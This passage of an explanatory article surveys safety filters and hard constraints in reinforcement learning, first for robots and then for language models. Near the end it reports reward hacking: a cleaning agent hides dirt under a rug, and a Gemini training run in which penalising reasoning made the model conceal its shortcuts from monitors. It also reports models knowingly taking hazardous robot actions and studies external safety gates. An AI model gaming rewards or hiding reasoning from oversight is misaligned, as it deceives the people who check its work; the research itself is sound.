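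A robot's torque limits can create the same conflict. The definition Yang and colleagues use assumes unlimited inputs, so their theorem doesn't cover it. When the conflict arises, the filter can only relax the condition or command a torque the motor can't produce, and the guarantee no longer holds in either case.

Engineers can avoid the conflict by choosing a smaller α. With α = 0.5, the required deceleration at 20 m is exactly 5 m/s², but the vehicle is limited to 10 m/s at that distance, even though it could stop in time from 14 m/s. A barrier that includes the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2a), would permit 14 m/s. But this barrier describes the vehicle's viability kernel, and for most robots, finding the kernel is the problem the filter was supposed to make easier.

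### Training a humanoid with a barrier function

Yang and colleagues used the barrier in training and then removed it. During training, the filter corrected the policy's actions, and the policy lost reward whenever its proposed action would have broken the barrier condition. They first tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 test environments.

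| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did well while the filter was running. Without the filter, the policy did worse than one that had never had a filter. The filter had corrected its bad proposals during training, so nothing had discouraged the policy from driving at obstacles.

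For policies that had to act on their own, most of the benefit came from the reward term. Adding the filter raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The difference was clearer with random disturbances to the robot's motion, where the success rate was 91.7% with the filter and 87.6% without it. The filter also prevented violations during training, which would matter on a real machine, but this training was in simulation.

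They then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on those stairs and stumbled.

The barrier functions for these tasks used very simple models. The obstacle-avoidance model treated the robot as a disc that could move in any direction, and the stair model covered only the position of the swinging foot. A safety proof for a disc guarantees little about a legged robot that can slip or fall. Yang and colleagues left out the filter at deployment because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid. This is a sensible engineering decision, but it means the real robot relies on a policy trained to act cautiously, with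 no safety guarantee. In the navigation test, such policies still failed about 7% of the time.

### ATACOM and robot arms

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") redefines the agent's actions so that every action is safe. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by ATACOM's developers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point on a sphere stays on it as long as it moves in directions along the surface. An agent that can choose only those directions can therefore explore at random without leaving the surface.

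An inequality such as "stay at least 10 cm from the table edge" doesn't define a surface. ATACOM therefore adds a slack variable μ for each inequality, which records the remaining room and turns the inequality into an equation. With n joints and k constraints, there are n + k variables and k equations, so the agent still has n independent directions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) gives the construction, which for a robot with directly commanded joint speeds has the form

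$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot q \\ \dot\mu \end{pmatrix} = N a - K_c\, J^{\dagger}\, \bar c(q,\mu).$$

Here q is the position of the joints, a is the agent's action, and c̄ is the set of constraint functions, which equal zero on the surface. J is the matrix of their derivatives and J† is its pseudoinverse. The columns of N are the directions along the surface, and the last term pulls the robot back to the surface if it drifts off.

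The robot needs this correction because it moves in small straight steps. On a sphere with a radius of 1 m, a 10 cm step tangent to the surface ends 5 mm outside it. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, but no step size eliminates it, so the developers promise only that violations can be made arbitrarily small. They consider this acceptable because real sensors and motors are imprecise. It is clearly acceptable for a joint limit with a few millimetres to spare, but the method strictly satisfies a hard constraint only if engineers build in a margin.

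The developers combined ATACOM with soft actor-critic to teach two simulated robots air hockey. A planar arm had to keep its mallet away from the edges of the table, and a Kuka iiwa 14 arm had to keep its mallet on the table without hitting anything. Both learned good policies quickly, with small constraint violations throughout. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) reports that the method also learned to play air hockey safely on a real robot, and proves that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations.

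ATACOM requires constraints to be differentiable functions of quantities the robot controls, such as its joint angles. When other things move by themselves, it ensures safety at each step but not over the long term. Its developers give the example of an animal that dodges each predator while the group gradually surrounds it. ATACOM has no counterpart to a shield's backwards calculation, so it can't detect when the robot is about to run out of safe actions.

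### Checking for a backup plan

A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe region. It requires a backup controller and a small set of states in which that controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the action the policy proposes and predict the next state.
2. Simulate the backup controller from there for N steps.
3. If the system stays within its limits and ends in the known safe set, carry out the action.
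4. Otherwise, use the backup controller's action instead.

For a cart approaching a wall, the backup plan is full braking and the safe set is the states in which the cart is standing still. Suppose the cart is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s². If the policy chooses to accelerate at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the cart would end up 10.98 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and need 11.03 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action. If the policy chooses to keep a steady speed for the same time, the cart would be 11 m away and need 10 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action.

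The filter accepts an action only if a workable backup plan exists afterwards, so the system can follow that plan if the next proposal is rejected. An agent that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, as long as the predictions are correct. If they aren't, the filter has to check every outcome that the model error and disturbances allow. The range of outcomes usually grows over the N steps, so a poor model makes the filter reject many actions that would have been safe.

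In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let the agent learn the model as it acts. A Gaussian process predicts the states the system would pass through under the backup controller, with an ellipsoid of uncertainty around each. The filter accepts an action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the limits and the last one lies inside the safe set. The method needs a linear backup controller and a matching safe set from the start.

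The filter was tested on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows four of the tasks, with the mean return followed by the probability of a safe episode at the end of training. Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) is an earlier filter that uses the exact dynamics, and it ran without noise or disturbances.

| Task | Learned-model filter | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
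|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart with a pole | 31, 100% | 65, 100% | 152, 98% | 171, 81% |
| Mountain car | 91, 100% | 81, 100% | −30, 99.5% | 73, 88% |
| Navigation, second version | 23, 100% | 20, 100% | 15, 94% | 34, 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

The filtered agent was safe at the end of training on all ten tasks. The proven bounds were lower, between 90% and 99%, because the allowance for error at each step adds up. On the Hopper, an allowance of one in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 90%. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate uncertainty accurately. The guarantee assumes accurate estimates, so it doesn't cover this early period.

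CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller, so the comparison with them isn't entirely fair. Even so, the filter's caution on the cart with a pole removed the last 2% of unsafe episodes but reduced the return to about a fifth of CPO's. That tradeoff is right for a hard constraint, but a less restrictive filter might have achieved the same safety with more reward, as DMPS did with a better model.

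### Model predictive control

Engineers who have a model can also control the system without learning. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to plan the next N actions, choosing the plan with the best predicted result among those that satisfy every constraint. The controller carries out the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Refineries and chemical plants have used MPC for decades, largely because it handles limits on both actions and states directly.

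MPC can brake the cart too late if its plans cover too short a time, just as a mask that checks only the next step can. The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a state known to be safe, as a predictive filter does. The two methods are closely related. The main difference is that MPC chooses the action, while the filter checks or corrects an action proposed by another controller.

| Method | What engineers must supply | What the guarantee assumes |
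|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Finite model of the system | The model contains every transition that can occur |
| Control barrier function | A function h and a model of how actions change it | Some available action always meets the condition, errors have a known bound, and time steps are short |
| Predictive filter | Model, backup controller and safe set | Errors have a known bound, and a backup plan exists at the start |
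| MPC | Model, objective and safe final states | The same, and the solver finds a valid plan in time |

A model that is good enough for a filter is often good enough for MPC, so MPC is the baseline a filtered policy should have to beat. Learning has an advantage when the reward depends on events far in the future, when the task is hard to write down as an objective, or when there isn't time to solve an optimisation problem between actions. A walking robot may meet all these conditions. A cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes has plenty of time to plan, so the case for learning there depends on how hard the plant is to model.

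The studies of shields and filters described here rarely test a learned policy and its filter against a good planner with the same model. Yang and colleagues compare variants of their own method, and Goodall and Belardinelli compare theirs with two learning algorithms and two other filters. Their results show that a filter makes learning safer, but not that the filtered policy is better than such a planner.

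### What filters cost the learner

Besides making the agent cautious, a filter changes the task the agent learns. In tests by Brorholt and colleagues, reward dropped on several tasks when the program updated the shield, because actions that had worked before now had different effects. Filters that move an action to the nearest safe one also cause the loss of gradients described for projection.

Even a policy that succeeds with a safety filter may be unsafe without it. When Goodall and Belardinelli ran their policies without the filter at the end of training, the policies still broke the constraints in pursuit of reward, although the algorithm ends each simulated episode at the first violation to teach them the limits. The filter therefore has to stay in place after training, as an action mask does. If it fails, the system is left with a policy that may never have learned to avoid danger.

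The main drawback of safety filters may be the engineering time they require. In a simulated air hockey task from *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the constraints for a single robot arm include joint limits, several planes around the table and minimum heights for selected parts of the arm. Goodall and Belardinelli had to linearise the Hopper's dynamics, design a balancing controller and verify a region in which the controller works. Much of this work has to be repeated for a different robot. Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it avoids such work, and a model-free algorithm can move from one task to the next with few changes.

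### Reinforcement learning or control engineering?

One view is that these results should be credited to control engineering, because the engineer supplies the constraint, the model and the proof, and the proof would hold even if the policy chose its actions at random. The Hopper is the clearest example. The filter intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the hand-designed controller did all the balancing. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forwards. By the usual measures, the agent was perfectly safe and had a high return, even though the learned policy contributed nothing.

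The opposite view is that a learning system should be judged as a whole. People still consider AlphaZero a success even though a program listed the legal moves. The filter for an air hockey robot keeps the arm away from the table's edges, but the robot still has to learn how to hit the puck towards the goal. On this view, dividing the work is good design because engineers can specify where the arm must not go much more easily than how it should play.

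Safety filters show that engineers can use reinforcement learning under hard constraints when they have a good model and a reliable fallback, but not that an agent can learn to satisfy such constraints by itself. The policy trained only with a filter had a 38.7% success rate, which suggests that agents often don't learn to do this. Judging how much the learning adds in a particular case requires knowing how often the filter steps in and how well the backup controller or MPC would have done alone.

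## Hard constraints in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning now plays a large part in training language models, and the definitions used for robots carry over to them. The state is the text so far: the user's request, the model's output and any results from tools such as a database search. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or the next tool call. Some researchers use coarser definitions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, treats a model as a policy that turns a prompt into a complete response, so each episode has a single step.

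For a language model that only writes text, the hard part is defining which texts are violations. Predicting the next state is trivial, because it is always the old text plus the new token. Engineers who build a cart, by contrast, know exactly what a collision is but may have trouble predicting how the cart will move.

### Valid syntax and permitted tools

Limits on actions are about as easy to enforce in language models as in chess. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program masks every token that the required format's grammar rules out. If a number has to follow the label "temperature", the mask leaves only tokens that can begin a number. The finished output then has valid syntax, even if the model would otherwise get the format wrong.

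The mask also avoids dead ends, because a program can work out from the grammar whether a partial text can still become valid. A length limit can break this guarantee. If six brackets are open and each needs its own closing token, a model with only five tokens left cannot produce valid output. Just as the cart has to brake early enough, the program has to start closing brackets while enough tokens remain.

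Masking one token at a time can also change the content of the answer. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are. If a program generated complete answers and discarded the invalid ones, 92% of the remaining answers would start with B. A mask allows both first tokens, so 90% of the answers still start with A and then continue in a way that the model would rarely produce without the mask.

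Permission checks do the same job for tool calls. The program that runs them can refuse any call on a list, such as payments or file deletions, whatever the model outputs. The list restricts commands, but people usually care about their effects. A model that may not delete files but may run scripts can still overwrite a file. "No file may be lost" is a state constraint, so engineers have to either find and block every command that could violate it or take away the model's write access.

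### Constraints without a formula

"Never leak private data" is a typical state constraint for a language model. Whether a sentence breaks it depends on who reads the sentence and what they already know. A hospital's assistant may give a patient's admission date to a nurse but not to a journalist. Two answers that are harmless separately may identify the patient together. Masking the patient's name doesn't help much, because the model can describe the patient in other words. Reachability methods and barrier functions start from a function h that measures how far a state is from a violation, and nobody has such a function for privacy.

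The same problem arises when language models control robots. A specification can't list every context that makes a routine action dangerous. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives the example of pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker, which is routine in a laboratory unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid.

Alt tested six models on eleven tasks of this kind, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard somewhere in the scene. In the simulator, a program could detect violations with hand-written rules because simulated objects, unlike real ones, carried tags for properties such as their contents. When the models only described what a robot should do, another language model had to judge their answers. In a sample of 50 answers, it agreed with Alt on 48, and both disagreements were false alarms. Alt also confirmed all 33 of its "safe" verdicts on the tasks with a hazard, but a sample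 that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 9% among such verdicts.

The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, though Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of episodes, depending on the setting.

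In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted, so better recognition of violations would not be enough to prevent them.

### Training with a reward model and a cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on goals that nobody can write down. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a constraint to this procedure. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model C learned from the harmlessness judgements. C is positive for a response it classifies as harmful and negative for one it classifies as harmless.

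Their stated goal was a hard constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all responses, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where d is a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. A Lagrange multiplier joins the two scores and adjusts during training.

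This limit of zero is much softer than the one that caused so much trouble for constrained policy optimisation, because costs here can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses score −2 and 10 score +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the constraint with d = 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. Negative costs also allow the multiplier to come down again once the average is low enough.

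Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses from a model with seven billion parameters from 53% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. The model also became more helpful. Many of the test prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke harm, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer harmful responses. Even so, the training did not enforce a hard constraint, which would allow no harmful responses.

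The cost model was also unreliable. In the third round it classified 86% of test responses correctly. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and engineers used it to filter 10,000 responses of which 245 were harmful, it would miss about 34 of those and block nearly 1,400 harmless ones. More careful labelling might help, but the annotators' agreement rate on safety was only 67%.

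Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test. Their algorithm trains a model using a pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then tests it on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is at or below the limit, and otherwise returns nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore doesn't return a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. In their experiment on this guarantee, they used δ = 0.1, and none of 30 trials failed.

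The high-confidence bound is still on the average cost, so a model can pass even if many of its responses are harmful. For example, if 4,000 test responses have a mean cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 10, the upper bound on the mean is about −4.8, and the model easily passes a limit of zero. But if the costs are normally distributed, about 31% of the responses have a cost above zero and are therefore harmful.

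The models that Chittepu and colleagues trained did much better, with 97% to 99% of responses classified as safe. However, the classifications came from the same cost model that guided training, so they miss any harms that model fails to recognise. The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompt, but people who want harmful answers will try new wordings.

Other successors change different parts of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses part of the problem with averages. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a constrained MDP with no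 fixed end and proves that its algorithms converge.

The safety guarantee in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also covers the slightly altered copies of the policy that some algorithms run during training to collect human feedback.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

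*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words related to cheating. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

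If those features are a good measure of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

If a penalty p applies only when the model mentions a shortcut, the expected penalty is p × m, where m is the probability of a mention. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 unit of reward and the penalty is 1.5. At the start of Google's run, m was 88.8%, so the expected penalty would be 1.33, which is more than the shortcut gains. By the end, m had fallen to 63.6%, and the expected penalty would be 0.95, which is less than the gain. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making either shortcuts or mentions rarer, and raising p strengthens the pressure towards both. Google gives the result as an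 example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

To constrain the act itself, engineers need a cost that registers every instance of it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates such a cost in a toy example. A cleaning robot earns reward for each square that a sensor reads as clean, and it can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. An agent trained only on the sensor's readings hid dirt and carried none to the bin.

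Osei then defined the cost as the number of pieces of dirt the robot covers, plus one if it is still holding a piece at the end. For every episode,

$$\text{squares newly read as clean} = \text{pieces delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If a program caps the cost at K, the number of pieces delivered is always at least the sensor's count minus K. But Osei tested only a fixed penalty. With that penalty, the agent stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, but it ended the episode holding a third piece.

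The equation holds because the program has a complete record of the rugs and the dirt, but nobody has a complete record of the possible shortcuts in a programming task. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but a lower rate of cheating satisfies only a soft constraint.

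### Checking a robot's actions from outside

A check outside the model can block a harmful action that training failed to stop the model from proposing. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests such checks on robot arms controlled by general-purpose models. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one task, the robot must put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in between, and in another, a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. Carrying a knife over someone's hand is a violation even if the robot doesn't drop it, because potential harm counts.

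LEASH, a system of safety checks for robots, has three gates. The first reviews the user's request, the second reviews each action before the robot carries it out, and the third reviews pouring and gripper opening just before they happen. At each gate, a separate model looks at the camera images and gives a safety score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks anything that does not score above a threshold. After a block, the controlling model has to propose another action or stop. LEASH is structured like a safety filter, but it uses a learned judge instead of a model of the system's dynamics and a proof of safety.

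| Controlling model | Simulation: harm without LEASH | Simulation: harm with LEASH | Physical robot: harmful runs without LEASH | Physical robot: harmful runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
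| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm fell in every comparison, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose. But 13 runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 21%. The 276 simulated runs of GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence. They would put the rate below about 1% if they were independent, but they were not, because each of 92 tasks was run three times.

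Inaction also partly explains why four models had no harmful runs on the physical robot under LEASH. Each of them completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. None completed the other two tasks, with or without LEASH, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. In many runs of these two tasks, the robot never began the required movement.

The gates account for only part of the improvement. LEASH also gives the controlling model a written safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the two parts separately. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. For these two models, more than 99.9% of the actions that passed the later gates were safe. Weaker models proposed more unsafe actions, and some of these passed the gates.

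Part of the remaining harm came from unsteady movement. Grok 4.7 hit the tabletop and a camera, and GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in simulation. A conventional safety filter is well suited to preventing such collisions, but it would let the arm lower a phone into a bowl of water unless an engineer had thought to forbid it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this without LEASH.
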